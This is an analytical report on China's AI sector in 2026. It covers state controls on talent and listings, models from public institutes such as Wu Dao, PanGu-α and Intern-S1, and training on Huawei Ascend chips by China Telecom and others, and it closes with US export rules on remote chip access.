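Some founders, researchers and executives at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now need official approval to go abroad, according to *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. State-owned companies have long held their senior executives' passports, but applying such limits to private firms is unusual. Officials choose whom to restrict based on their importance to the country, not just their rank or employer. It is unclear how many people this affects. In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of certain AI and chip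 executives also need approval, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026).

A separate regulation that took effect that month allows exit bans on Chinese citizens who break export-control or technology-transfer rules in a way that may endanger national, industrial or technological security. The regulation sets no maximum length for these bans, and people may get no warning, according to The National Law Review's *China Links Export Controls to Exit Bans*. China's immigration agency says the regulation will not restrict normal travel, according to Global Times' *New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won’t restrict normal activities* (2026).

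These limits could backfire. Bloomberg notes that engineers with global ambitions may leave earlier in their careers, before anyone considers them important enough to restrict.

### Permission to list

Many Chinese start-ups are "red chips", companies registered abroad, often in a tax haven, that do their business in China. Before March 2023, they could list on foreign exchanges without Chinese approval. In November 2026 the securities regulator told law firms that red chips founded since March 2023 must move their registration to China before listing anywhere outside the mainland, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Beijing to bar young ‘red-chip’ firms from listing outside mainland China*.

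Reuters counts six approvals for red chips to list in Hong Kong so far in 2026, down from 50 in 2025. The 2025 figure may be too high, since the article also cites a law firm's count that implies fewer than 26, but approvals have fallen sharply on either count. StepFun has been moving its registration to China. Moonshot is dismantling its offshore structure too, and its listing will probably slip to 2027, according to *ИИ-стартап Moonshot AI отложил выход на биржу из-за требований Пекина* (Многословный, 2026), which summarizes a Financial Times report.

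At home, the same regulator is making listings easier. In June it promised to open a special listing route on Shanghai's STAR Market to large-model developers, according to Global Times' *China's top securities regulator to expand support for IPOs in AI field* (2026).

Companies can also suffer when a political patron comes under investigation. On 24 November the party's anti-corruption body announced that it was investigating Chen Jining, the Shanghai party chief, who had promoted the city's AI start-ups. StepFun and Infinigence, which rents out computing power, soon halted plans to list in Hong Kong, according to *Chinese AI firms halt IPO plans after Shanghai party chief's downfall*, another Reuters report, published by Business Standard. The securities regulator is reviewing investments linked to Chen. Reuters has not established wrongdoing by either company, and nothing suggests the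 investigation was intended as AI policy.

### Central plan or private competition

Qian calls Chinese AI "a free-for-all, not a central plan", based on more than 6,000 registry records in two datasets, up to November 2025. One dataset lists generative AI services open to the public and who built or deployed them. The other lists the algorithms that produce text, images, sound or video, and Qian uses it to see what the leading developers are making.

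Private companies have dominated the building and deployment of models since 2023. Among state-owned companies, China Mobile filed three models, China Telecom five and the computing group Inspur seven. Some public bodies, such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory, build general models, but more build narrow ones. Tongji University filed CivilGPT, for civil engineering, and a government centre in Guangxi filed a model for Chinese and Southeast Asian law. Public hospitals deployed five medical assistants, and state-controlled banks deployed seven customer-service bots.

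Qian states three limits of the registry. First, it records model families, not versions, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share one entry. It therefore can't show who is improving fastest, and CivilGPT counts as much as DeepSeek. Second, it covers only services open to the public in China, which leaves out companies' internal tools, overseas products and military research, where the state's role may be largest. Third, approval takes months, so the registry's dates lag behind the models' development.

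Remler, by contrast, argues that the Communist Party treats AI as an instrument of state power and that companies lack the "legal basis or political space" to refuse its requests. But Remler concedes that practical difficulties slow the army's adoption of civilian technology.

These claims are mostly compatible, because Qian counts who builds what, while Remler describes what happens when the party makes a demand. A company can choose its own products for years and still have to obey an order from the party. Manus's founders built an agent, moved it abroad and sold it, apparently without anyone telling them to, and then the planning commission had the sale undone.

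The two do conflict where Remler writes that the party "collapses the boundaries between state, military, and private sector". The companies' behavior shows that a boundary remains. Alibaba publicly asked for looser rules on training data in 2024. Red-chip firms kept applying to list abroad after the regulator questioned the practice in March 2026. DeepSeek took money from state investors but gave nearly all of them no vote. Carnegie Endowment (2024) also found that the rules themselves came out of a repeated back-and-forth in which Xi Jinping and other top leaders were not the key players.

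A different weakness of Qian's evidence is that the records stop in November 2025, before the order on Manus, the guidance on American capital and the reports of travel approvals at private firms. Officials have since gained much more say over who may own a leading developer and who may leave it, which a count of filings would not show.

Neither author's evidence shows officials routinely choosing what private companies build, but the release of model weights may become the first big exception. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) argues that the government could stop these releases at any time, so officials must have found the risks acceptable so far. When Alibaba kept its best model closed in the spring of 2026, rivals went on publishing theirs. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* takes this as a sign of company strategy, not government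 influence. But by July the commerce ministry was talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). It was unclear then whether any limits would take effect. If they do, Z.ai and others could lose the free releases that won them users abroad, and officials would be deciding what form a private company's main product takes.

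## Models published by the public institutes

The public institutes' models are a result of direct state funding for AI research. In the spring of 2021, two institutes, one after the other, announced the largest language model yet trained in China. Five years later, many of the institutes' new models are built on weights that a private company trained and released for free.

Four institutes matter most here.

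| Institute | Opened | Government behind it | Main models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) | 2018 | City of Beijing | Wu Dao, Emu |
| Peng Cheng Laboratory, Shenzhen | 2018 | Shenzhen and Guangdong province; now in the national laboratory system | PanGu-α, with Huawei |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | 2020 | City of Shanghai | InternLM, Intern-S1, Intern-S2 |
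| Institute of Automation, Beijing | 1956 | Chinese Academy of Sciences, a central government body | Zidong Taichu |

BAAI is a non-profit whose founding members include companies and universities. It is small for its reputation, with about 100 employees in 2023. A fifth body, the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, mostly looks for alternatives to large language models.

### Wu Dao 2.0

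BAAI started work on Wu Dao in October 2020, a few months after OpenAI published GPT-3, and announced version 2.0 at the end of May 2021. The model handled text and images and had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times GPT-3's 175 billion. BAAI's chairman described it as an attempt to build the biggest and most powerful model possible.

The factor of ten is misleading because the two models are different kinds of network. GPT-3 is dense, so it uses all its parameters to process every token. Wu Dao 2.0 is a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, as Kimi K2 does. BAAI trained Wu Dao 2.0 with FastMoE, software that He, Qiu and colleagues presented in *FastMoE* (2021). Until then, training a mixture of experts across many machines required Google's chips and code.

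### How mixture-of-experts routing works

Each layer of a dense language model contains a large block of parameters that every token passes through. A mixture-of-experts layer has many such blocks, called experts, and a small router that picks a few of them for each token. *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026), a technical report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, gives the standard formula. For a token x, the layer's output is

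y = Σ wᵢ Eᵢ(x), where wᵢ = pᵢ / Σ pⱼ

Both sums cover only the K experts that the router picks. Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and pᵢ is the share that the router assigns to it. The shares of all the experts, picked or not, add up to 1. Dividing by the sum of the picked shares makes the final weights add up to 1.

Suppose a layer has four experts, the router picks two, and the shares for some token are 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. The router picks experts 1 and 2, whose shares add up to 0.80, so their weights are 0.50/0.80 = 0.625 and 0.30/0.80 = 0.375. If expert 1 outputs 8 and expert 2 outputs 4, the layer outputs 0.625 × 8 + 0.375 × 4 = 6.5. (Real experts output long lists of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same for each number.) Experts 3 and 4 do not run for this token, so if each expert has a million parameters, the layer uses two million of its four million parameters.

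Adding experts therefore makes a model bigger without increasing the computation per token. To measure the benefit, He and colleagues trained two small models for 70 hours each on eight graphics processors. One was dense, and the other had 96 experts in each layer and used two per token. Each expert was half the width of the dense model's block, so both models did nearly the same arithmetic per token. The second model had 48 times as many parameters in those layers. It trained at only a third of the speed, partly because the processors had to send tokens to one another, but it still reached a lower prediction error within the 70 hours. The improvement was not proportional to the number of added parameters.

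If Wu Dao 2.0 also used two of every 96 experts for each token, and nearly all its parameters were in the experts, it applied about 36 billion parameters to each token, a fifth of GPT-3's number. The real proportion of experts used may have been quite different. The example only shows that a model with ten times GPT-3's total parameters can use less computation per token.

Outsiders could check very little about Wu Dao 2.0. BAAI showed that the model could write poems, caption pictures and generate images, but gave few details of its training method or data. FastMoE's code was public, but the paper by He and colleagues came out before Wu Dao 2.0 and covers only small experiments. *DeepSpeed-MoE* (2022), a paper on a rival system from Microsoft, noted in January 2022 that results of large-scale training with FastMoE were still not available.

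### Emu3 and one objective for text, images and video

With its later Emu models, BAAI shifted its focus from model size to training method, exploring whether a single method could cover text, images and video. *Emu3* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) argues that next-token prediction is enough for all three.

Language models learn by predicting the next token, and this method can be extended to pictures by turning them into tokens too. A separate program cuts an image into patches and replaces each patch with the closest entry in a fixed list of visual codes. A video becomes a longer series of these codes. The network learns to predict the next number in a single sequence, where some numbers stand for pieces of words and others for pieces of pictures. It draws a picture by continuing a caption with visual codes, which a decoder turns into pixels, and describes a picture by continuing its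 visual codes with text.

Most image generators of the time instead used diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step. Emu3's approach is simpler because it uses one network and one objective for everything, and engineers can reuse methods developed for language models. But each picture requires many tokens, which the model has to produce one after another. The Emu3 team was small, with 21 contributors and three senior leads.

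### PanGu-α and how to split a model across 2,048 chips

Peng Cheng Laboratory and Huawei announced their own record-size model, PanGu-α, about a month before Wu Dao 2.0. It is dense, like GPT-3, so its 207 billion parameters can be compared directly with GPT-3's 175 billion. In *PanGu-α*, Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2021) describe their data and engineering in far more detail than BAAI did for Wu Dao.

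They collected nearly 80 terabytes of raw text and kept 1.1 terabytes. Their filters removed advertisements, pages with less than 60 percent Chinese characters, and documents with more than three entries from a hand-made list of 724 "sensitive words".

The main engineering problem was memory. The parameters alone took up about 750 gigabytes, while one of Huawei's Ascend 910 chips, like other AI chips of the time, held 30 to 40. Training needs several times more memory than storage does. The team combined five techniques:

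1. They cut the model's 64 layers into 16 stages of four layers and gave each stage to a different server. Text moves through the servers as on an assembly line.
2. Inside a server, they cut the large tables of parameters in each layer into eight slices, one per chip.
3. They ran 16 copies of this whole arrangement on different pieces of text and combined the resulting adjustments to the parameters.
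4. Training keeps extra running figures for every parameter. The copies shared these out among themselves, so that each chip did not have to store a full set.
5. Chips threw away some intermediate results and recomputed them when needed, which costs time but saves memory.

Training used 16 × 8 × 16 = 2,048 chips. Each copy of the model is spread over 128 chips, so each chip holds about 6 gigabytes of parameters and has room for other data. Slicing a layer requires constant communication between chips, so the team did it inside a server, where connections are fastest. They put the 16 copies in separate racks because connections between racks are slowest.

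The tests of PanGu-α are much less impressive than its engineering. Zeng and colleagues trained three sizes of the model but ran the standard Chinese tasks only on the two smaller ones. With a few worked examples in the prompt, the 2.6-billion-parameter model beat CPM, an earlier Chinese model of the same size, on 14 of 16 tasks. The 13-billion-parameter model scored about 3 points higher on average than the 2.6-billion one, but somewhat lower on tasks that test whether one sentence follows from another.

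The only results available for the full-size model are samples of its writing and a perplexity score, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Its perplexity was 15.59, against 17.69 for the 13-billion version and 19.33 for the smallest (lower is better). A score of 15.59 means that predicting each token was, on average, as uncertain as an even choice among about 16 candidates. The team judged roughly 90 percent of the model's output acceptable in its best genres, such as poetry and summaries. The model's error was still falling when training stopped, and the team called its models under-trained.

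At publication, the team had released the software for splitting a model across chips, so readers could check the method. The team was still looking for a way to give others access to the models, so readers could not check the results.

### Shanghai's models for science

The Shanghai AI Laboratory has published the most of the four in recent years. It began in 2023 with InternLM, a family of general language models, and has since concentrated on science.

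*Intern-S1* (2025) describes the lab's first large scientific model, which combines two existing networks. Alibaba's Qwen3 handles language with 235 billion parameters, and the lab's own network handles images with 6 billion, for a total of 241 billion. The lab then trained the combined model on 5 trillion more tokens, half of them scientific. Only about 2 percent of web pages were in the scientific fields the lab wanted, and its filters raised that share to over 50 percent.

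Intern-S1 has a new tokenizer that treats scientific notation separately from ordinary text. The letter C means carbon in a chemical formula, cytosine in a DNA sequence and the third option in a multiple-choice question, but ordinary models use the same internal representation for all three. Intern-S1 first detects the type of each string, then splits and represents it accordingly. It fits up to 70 percent more characters of a molecular formula into each token than the models the lab compared it with, which reduces computation.

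Seven months later, *Intern-S1-Pro* raised the total to a trillion parameters by adding more experts. It uses 22 billion parameters per token, fewer than the 28 billion that the lab gives for Intern-S1. The lab also changed the routing. Different chips hold different experts, and if the router sends many tokens to the same few experts, one chip runs out of memory while others wait. The lab therefore sorts the experts into eight groups, one per chip, and the router picks the best expert in each group. In the earlier example with four experts, two groups would force the router to take experts 1 and 3 instead of 1 and 2. The choice is slightly worse for that token, but every chip gets the same amount of work.

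The lab tested Intern-S1-Pro against several other models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which has the same total size.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Intern-S1-Pro | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SciReasoner | Reasoning in ten scientific disciplines | 55.5 | 15.3 | 13.6 |
| Biology-Instruction | DNA, RNA and protein sequences | 52.5 | 10.7 | 10.2 |
| SmolInstruct | Small molecules | 74.8 | 53.5 | 48.2 |
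| SFE | Scientific images and raw data | 52.7 | 53.7 | 47.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge and reasoning | 86.6 | 87.1 | 85.9 |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 93.1 | 96.1 | 100.0 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | Programming | 74.3 | 85.0 | 87.7 |

Another experiment in *Intern-S1-Pro* suggests that training on the tasks explains much of the model's large science lead in the first two rows. For the biology benchmark, the lab compared its model with a specialized one trained on the same underlying dataset. The specialized model averaged 39.2 and Intern-S1-Pro 52.5. General models such as GPT-5.2, which had presumably not been trained on these tasks, scored around 10. Such training alone thus seems to account for about two-thirds of Intern-S1-Pro's lead over GPT-5.2.

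The remaining third is a real result. Intern-S1-Pro beat the specialized model on 17 of 21 biological tasks, which supports the lab's argument that a large general model can outdo a specialized one when both learn from similar data. But it is unlikely to be five times as good as GPT-5.2 on a new kind of biological problem that has no training set. It trails Kimi K2.5 on mathematics and programming, which every developer trains heavily for.

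*Intern-S2-Preview* (August 2026) describes a 397-billion-parameter successor that works as an agent. The lab gathered about 215,000 programming and command-line tasks from public collections, 80,000 of them from the American chip company Nvidia. The model attempts each task in an isolated copy of a computer system, and automatic tests check whether it has succeeded. To prevent cheating, the lab removes the project's history, which may contain the solution, and withholds the final tests until the attempt is over.

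A separate experiment adds expertise without retraining the main model. A second network of 4 billion parameters learns one field. Both networks predict each token, and a small router mixes their predictions. If the router gives the specialist a weight of 0.3, the final probability of a token is 0.7 times the main model's estimate plus 0.3 times the specialist's. Adding the specialist raised the score on the biology benchmark from 56.9 to 60.3. The same month, the lab's *Intern-S2-Mobius* (Hua, Hong and colleagues, 2026) explored a related idea, a model that separates knowledge from reasoning.

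The lab ran most of these tests itself, but anyone can download the weights of Intern-S1 and repeat the tests, which was never possible with Wu Dao 2.0.

### Zidong Taichu

The Institute of Automation's Zidong Taichu dates from 2021 and originally combined text, images and sound. Its latest version, ZDTaichu5.0-9B, is much smaller than the other models. It has about 9 billion parameters and combines Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B with an existing vision network, according to 赵 (2026) in *六款大模型上线国家超算互联网AI社区*, an article in a Chinese Academy of Sciences newspaper. It takes text, images and video and is meant for machines that operate in the physical world.

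The model scored highest among models under 10 billion parameters on eight of nine benchmarks of spatial understanding. A small model suits robots, which may have to run it on their own hardware.

### Why private companies took the lead

The institutes' recent models have something in common that their 2021 models did not.

| Model | Released by | Total parameters | Starting weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
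| Intern-S1 (2025) | Shanghai AI Laboratory | 241 billion | Alibaba's Qwen3-235B |
| Intern-S1-Pro (2026) | Shanghai AI Laboratory | 1 trillion | Intern-S1, so indirectly Alibaba's |
| ZDTaichu5.0-9B (2026) | Zidong Taichu | 9 billion | Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B |
| Atria Dawn Preview (2026) | Shanghai AI Laboratory | 744 billion | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 |
| Nex-N2.5 Max (2026) | Nex-AGI, a project of the Shanghai Innovation Institute | 1.6 trillion | DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base |

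Starting from someone else's weights is a sensible use of public money, but it makes these institutes depend on companies for the most expensive part of the work. If the Chinese government restricts the release of model weights, its own laboratories will need an exemption.

Computing budgets are one reason for the change. Peng Cheng had 2,048 chips for PanGu-α in 2021, a large number at the time, but moved half of them to other experiments partway through training. The Shanghai lab trained Intern-S1 on about a seventh as many tokens as Alibaba used for Qwen3-Max. Private funding has meanwhile grown greatly. Shanghai spends 1 billion yuan a year on computing vouchers for all its companies, according to Fudan University's *Governance Events* (2026), which reproduces an article from a state magazine. DeepSeek alone raised about 155 times as much in 2026. BAAI also faces US export restrictions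 because the Commerce Department put it on the Entity List in March 2025, alleging that it developed technology for military purposes.

People moved too. Two of China's strongest private developers now have leaders who helped write FastMoE, the software behind Wu Dao. *FastMoE* lists Jie Tang at Tsinghua University and BAAI, and Zhilin Yang at a start-up called Recurrent AI. In January 2026 both spoke at a Beijing summit, Tang as the founder of Zhipu (Z.ai) and Yang as the chief executive of Moonshot, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026).

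Zhipu grew out of Tsinghua in 2019, before BAAI began Wu Dao, and Yang was already involved in a company. The same people worked across a university, a public institute and a start-up, and shifted their main effort to the start-ups once language models could attract investors, so "brain drain" is not quite the right term. Moonshot's Kimi K3 passed Wu Dao's parameter count in July 2026, with 2.8 trillion, according to Global Times' *Moonshot AI releases ‘world’s largest open-source model’ Kimi K3* (2026).

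Some local governments now encourage researchers to leave and start companies. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, which the education ministry and the city set up, selects students for research projects run on an "investment-incubation-exit" model. Fudan University reports that the institute's staff and students have founded 24 companies with a combined value of more than 3 billion yuan. Officials who want an AI industry see these departures as a success, even if the institute's own models suffer.

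A third reason is feedback from users. A company with a popular chatbot or coding assistant sees what people ask for and where the model fails, and it earns money from fixing those failures. An institute that publishes weights and a paper learns much less from users. This explanation is plausible and fits Qian's finding that public bodies mostly build narrow models, but nobody seems to have measured how much feedback matters.

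Computing power is probably the largest factor. The Shanghai lab still has people who can design and train a trillion-parameter model, and *Intern-S1-Pro* shows that it can get the chips to do so. But the lab has not shown that it has enough computing power to train such a model from scratch every few months, as the leading companies do.

### What the institutes do now

Much of the institutes' current work supports other people's models. The Shanghai lab makes XTuner, which trains large models, and LMDeploy, which runs them. The lab reports that Intern-S1-Pro is four times the size of its predecessor but trains only about 20 percent less efficiently. During reinforcement learning for Intern-S2-Preview, a small draft model predicted several tokens ahead and the main model checked them all at once, which made training about 1.7 times as fast. BAAI maintains FlagAI, an open toolkit for training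 and running models, and publishes BGE, a series of models that turn text into numbers so that search engines can find passages with similar meanings.

For its Sciverse database, the Shanghai lab has converted more than 25 million scientific papers into a form that can be used to train models, according to Fudan University. The lab also develops test software such as AgentCompass, which it used to evaluate Intern-S1-Pro. Testing its own model with its own software gives the lab a conflict of interest. Publishing AgentCompass, as the lab has promised to do, would partly address this.

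The most ambitious projects aim to automate research. In July 2026 the Shanghai lab presented Shusheng-Duanyan, a platform meant to help scientists at every stage from hypothesis to experiment, according to TV Santiago's *Laboratorio chino lanza plataforma de IA enfocada en la investigación* (2026). Zhou Bowen, the lab's director, said the lab also backs risky projects by young researchers. Such support would fill a gap. At the January summit, Tencent's Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher, said Chinese researchers prefer problems that someone has already shown to be solvable. A public institute doesn't have to sell anything soon, so it should be better suited than a start-up to work that may fail.

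The Chinese Academy of Sciences released a similar system, ScienceOne 100, in April. Dozens of the academy's institutes contributed, according to *China’s New AI Model Highlights Unique Ecosystem Built on Tech Sharing* (2026), the Russian state outlet Sputnik's version of a Chinese state media report. The article credits the system's agents with identifying more than 11 previously unknown ways for particles to decay and with predicting every X-class solar flare, the strongest kind. Physicists can check the particle claim if the academy publishes the data. The solar flare claim means little without the number of false alarms, because a system that predicted a flare every day would also predict every flare that occurred.

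## State-owned companies and training on Chinese chips

In late November 2026, China Telecom released Xing4.1-Preview, an open-weight model with 285 billion parameters, of which it uses about 17 billion per token. The company trained it on 8,192 Huawei Ascend 910C chips. Chinese developers had mostly trained their models on Nvidia chips, which American export rules make increasingly hard to obtain. State-owned companies have put unusual effort into showing that Huawei's chips can replace Nvidia's.

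### Why a telephone company trains models

China Telecom has several reasons to do this work without a direct order. It rents out computing power, so software that makes Huawei's chips run faster makes its data centres more valuable. Its phone business brings in money whether or not its models lead the rankings, while a start-up that spent months adapting to a new chip could lose its customers. Its owner, the state, also wants domestic technology to succeed.

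China Telecom had already trained the TeleChat3 models on an older Huawei chip, the Ascend 910B, in Shanghai's Lingang district. The training used 15 trillion tokens, according to RCR Wireless News' *China Telecom built its own AI models with home-grown hardware* (2026). For Xing4.1, the company livestreamed its training system for three days, with more than 8,000 Ascend cards running, Global Times reports. The livestream did not show how efficiently the chips ran.

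### Designing a model around the chip

Most of a language model's arithmetic is matrix multiplication, in which a chip multiplies large tables of numbers. Multiplying two tables of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers takes a billion multiplications but only two million inputs, so the chip can use each input a thousand times. Vector work, such as rescaling a list or scoring the experts for routing, uses each number only a few times, so the chip spends much of its time waiting for data from memory.

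The Ascend 910C is strong at matrix operations but weaker at vector operations and short of memory bandwidth, according to *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026), the technical report from China Telecom's Xingchen AGI Lab. The lab therefore gave its model fewer, wider layers.

| | Baseline | Chosen design |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Layers | 60 | 45 |
| Experts per layer | 256 | 256 |
| Width of each expert | 1,536 | 2,048 |
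| Experts used per token | 6 | 8 |

The experts take up the same total space in both designs, because 60 × 1,536 = 45 × 2,048. But the chosen design has 15 fewer rounds of vector work per token and larger matrix multiplications. Training throughput, the number of tokens processed per second, rose by about 10 percent. The lab says the change preserved quality but publishes no scores for the two designs.

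The lab also reduced memory traffic. In ordinary attention, each token draws on all the tokens before it, which becomes slow in a long document. Xing4.1 uses DeepSeek's sparse attention, in which a small "indexer" scores the earlier tokens and the main network reads only the highest-scoring ones. Neighbouring layers share the indexer's choices. In a simulation using Huawei's software, this let the model read long prompts 4.68 times as fast as the lab's baseline, though the lab warns that the simulation may be optimistic.

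Some vector operations needed new code. *cmHC* (2026) describes a method for mixing the streams of information that pass between layers, and Xing4.1 uses a version of this method. Combining the method's small steps into one operation avoids writing every intermediate result to memory. On an Ascend 910C server, the combined operation ran more than four times as fast in the forward direction as the same steps built from standard parts of MindSpore, Huawei's software for building and training models. The speed-up applies only to this operation, not to the whole model.

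### Keeping thousands of chips busy

PanGu-α's engineers split the model into stages that work like an assembly line, which leaves some chips idle whenever a batch of work starts or ends. With p stages and m pieces of work in a batch, the idle share is (p − 1)/(m + p − 1). For four stages and eight pieces, that is 3/11 of the time, or 27 percent.

China Telecom removed the stages. Each chip stores slices of the layers, and the chips assemble each layer just before they need it, then discard the assembled copy. This requires the chips to exchange data constantly, so the lab keeps these exchanges inside a SuperPoD, a group of Huawei chips with very fast connections. Only the combined adjustments to the parameters travel between SuperPoDs.

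The lab measured this and other changes on 1,024 chips:

| Configuration | Seconds per training step |
| --- | --- |
| Four pipeline stages | 36.4 |
| Four stages, with interleaved work | 34.2 |
| No pipeline stages | 31.8 |
| No stages, no duplicated optimizer work | 28.9 |
| The same, plus selective recomputation | 26.9 |
| The same as the 28.9-second setup, plus early indexer training | 24.5 |

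The duplicated work came from Muon, the method that turns the model's errors into parameter adjustments. Muon needs a whole matrix at once, but each chip holds only a slice. Originally, every chip with a slice rebuilt the matrix and repeated the same calculation. Now one chip does this work and sends the results to the others.

Selective recomputation means storing some intermediate results and recalculating the rest when they are needed. For each operation, the lab measured how much time storing the output would save and how much memory it would occupy. It then chose the set of outputs that would save the most time in total while fitting in the available memory. Storing larger outputs did not always save more time. In one layer, storing one operation's 193-megabyte output saved 38 milliseconds, while storing another's 516-megabyte output saved only 13.

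Early indexer training produced the largest gain. The indexer has its own training signal, so the lab updates its error calculations layer by layer instead of keeping all the intermediate results until the main network finishes. This method and selective recomputation avoid recalculating some of the same operations, so their gains can't be added together.

The ordinary processors that assign work to the AI chips also affected training speed. Reserving some of these processors for training raised throughput by 1 to 2 percent on 512 chips and by 5 to 10 percent on 8,192. When thousands of chips have to exchange results, one late chip can delay many others.

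### What a 15 to 30 percent gain means

Global Times reports that the changes to the model and training system together raised throughput by 15 to 30 percent. At that rate, a 100-day training run would take 77 to 87 days. The figure compares China Telecom's system with an earlier version of itself, not with Nvidia's chips.

Cutting the time per step from 36.4 to 24.5 seconds raises throughput by 49 percent, well above the reported range of 15 to 30 percent. That range may use a better-tuned system as its baseline, or some of the gains may disappear on larger clusters. The lab's summary gives a figure of 16.1 percent for removing pipeline stages, but the measured times imply 14.5 percent.

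Each step covered 16 sequences of 262,144 tokens, or about 4.2 million tokens. Based on a step time of 24.5 seconds, a cluster eight times as large with no scaling losses would need about 127 days to train on 15 trillion tokens, the amount used for TeleChat3. A real run could be shorter because developers normally do most of their training on shorter sequences, which run faster.

*TeleChat to Xing4* doesn't report what share of the chips' theoretical speed training achieved, how often chips failed or how many tokens the model was trained on. Without these figures, outsiders can't work out how much more a training run costs on Huawei chips than on Nvidia chips. The lab is now training models of around a trillion parameters on Huawei's Ascend chips.

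China Telecom's evidence of training on Chinese chips is also stronger for pre-training, the initial learning from text, than for the entire process. The lab says it trained a smaller, 29-billion-parameter model entirely on Ascend, but it mentions the 8,192 chips only for the larger model's pre-training. Huawei says the larger model's full training process was domestic, according to the Taiwanese news site udn.com.

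In November, the model tied for third on agent tasks with 96.2 points and came third in programming with 73.3 on SuperCLUE, a Chinese set of benchmarks, udn.com reports. These scores are more useful than the company's description of the model's intended uses. unwire.hk's *中國電信用華為晶片預訓練 Xing4.1-Preview 動用 8,192 顆* (2026) warns readers not to mistake that description for an independent test.

According to *Китай обучил ИИ-модель на 285 млрд параметров* (2026), China Telecom also released the weights for PyTorch, the most widely used software for such models, so users don't need Huawei hardware to run the model. A revised vocabulary lets the model represent program code with 23 percent fewer tokens, which reduces the computing needed on any chip.

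### iFlytek, China Mobile and a Shenzhen institute

iFlytek, a speech and language technology company in Hefei, is linked to the state but not state-owned in the usual sense. China Mobile was its largest single shareholder at the end of 2024, with about 10 percent. In October 2026 iFlytek released Spark-X2.6, which has 293 billion parameters and uses 30 billion per token, according to Global Times (2026). The company runs it on a cluster of 10,000 domestic chips and says it has also overcome efficiency problems in training agents on such chips.

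iFlytek's chairman, Liu Qingfeng, said the model does better in real use than on public benchmarks, and named state-owned enterprises, schools, hospitals and courts as examples. Such customers have reason to care where the chips come from. But Liu's claim is hard to check without results from those customers, and a cluster that serves users doesn't show how the company trained the model.

China Mobile also develops its own models, under the name Jiutian. Its entries in the model registry do not show which chips it used.

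A team from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute and Huawei post-trained a much larger model, the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips, according to the Shenzhen government. Post-training is further training that improves a model's behaviour or skills after pre-training. The South China Morning Post reported the government's account, which Tom's Hardware then covered in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*.

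The team adjusted all the model's parameters, which takes much more memory than training a small added part. A common setup needs about 16 bytes per parameter during training, or roughly 26 terabytes for this model. Spread over 1,000 chips, that is about 26 gigabytes per chip, excluding intermediate results. The work shows that Ascend clusters can handle a model of this size, but pre-training one from scratch would take far more computation.

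### Private developers on Chinese chips

Private companies also train models on Chinese chips, and they use the largest clusters. Meituan, a delivery company, trained LongCat-2.0 on 50,000 domestic accelerators in June 2026, six times as many as China Telecom used. Global Times also reports that ByteDance has pre-trained its Seed-OSS models on domestic chips. Alibaba's chief executive told investors in November that the company is training its next Qwen model on chips from its subsidiary T-Head (Global Times). DeepSeek trained V4-Flash partly on Huawei chips, according to a Reuters report in The Daily Star, *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*.

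Moving to Chinese chips is easier for running a finished model than for training one. MiniMax's M4 produced 1,589 tokens per second on each of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips, about the same as some smaller models on Nvidia's GB300, according to MiniMax figures in Global Times. The Ascend has only 13 percent of the GB300's peak speed on 4-bit numbers but half its memory bandwidth. Generating text often depends more on memory than on arithmetic, so the Ascend's slower arithmetic matters less. But the comparison also reflects differences between the models, including the work M4's designers put into reducing computation.

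### Public computing centres

The government also tries to make domestic computing available to developers who can't build their own clusters. Its "East Data, West Computing" programme, approved in 2022, connects eight regional hubs and steers data centres towards western provinces, where land and electricity are cheaper. The wider national computing network is meant to let users rent spare capacity elsewhere in the country. Distant data centres are suitable for training because no user is waiting for an immediate answer.

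China had 2,592 exaflops of computing power for AI at the end of September 2026, up 146 percent in a year, according to Global Times. An exaflop is a billion billion operations per second. The total covers the whole country, not just public centres. The article doesn't specify the size of the numbers being processed, which can change the total greatly. An Ascend 950DT, for example, is twice as fast on 4-bit numbers as on 8-bit ones.

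Installed capacity is also a poor guide to use. There is no reliable national utilisation rate, but many centres stand partly or wholly idle, as Wang found. Developers meanwhile complain of shortages. MiniMax's founder gave M4 only 50 points out of 100 and blamed limited computing power. Shortages and idle centres can coexist if the unused chips are old, scattered in small centres or hard to program. BAAI's FlagOS software, which supports 35 chips from 21 makers, addresses the difficulty of programming them.

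### American export rules

Chinese companies could not buy the most advanced American chips, but until November 2026 they appeared free to rent time on them in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. The US Commerce Department now maintains that its 2023 rules already prohibited this, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). However, WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the department had earlier advised that computing services fell outside the rules.

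The new rule took effect on 19 November. Suppliers need a licence to send covered chips to any data centre in the world that will give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An Nvidia H100 scores about 16,000, so the limit equals roughly 750 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same figure.

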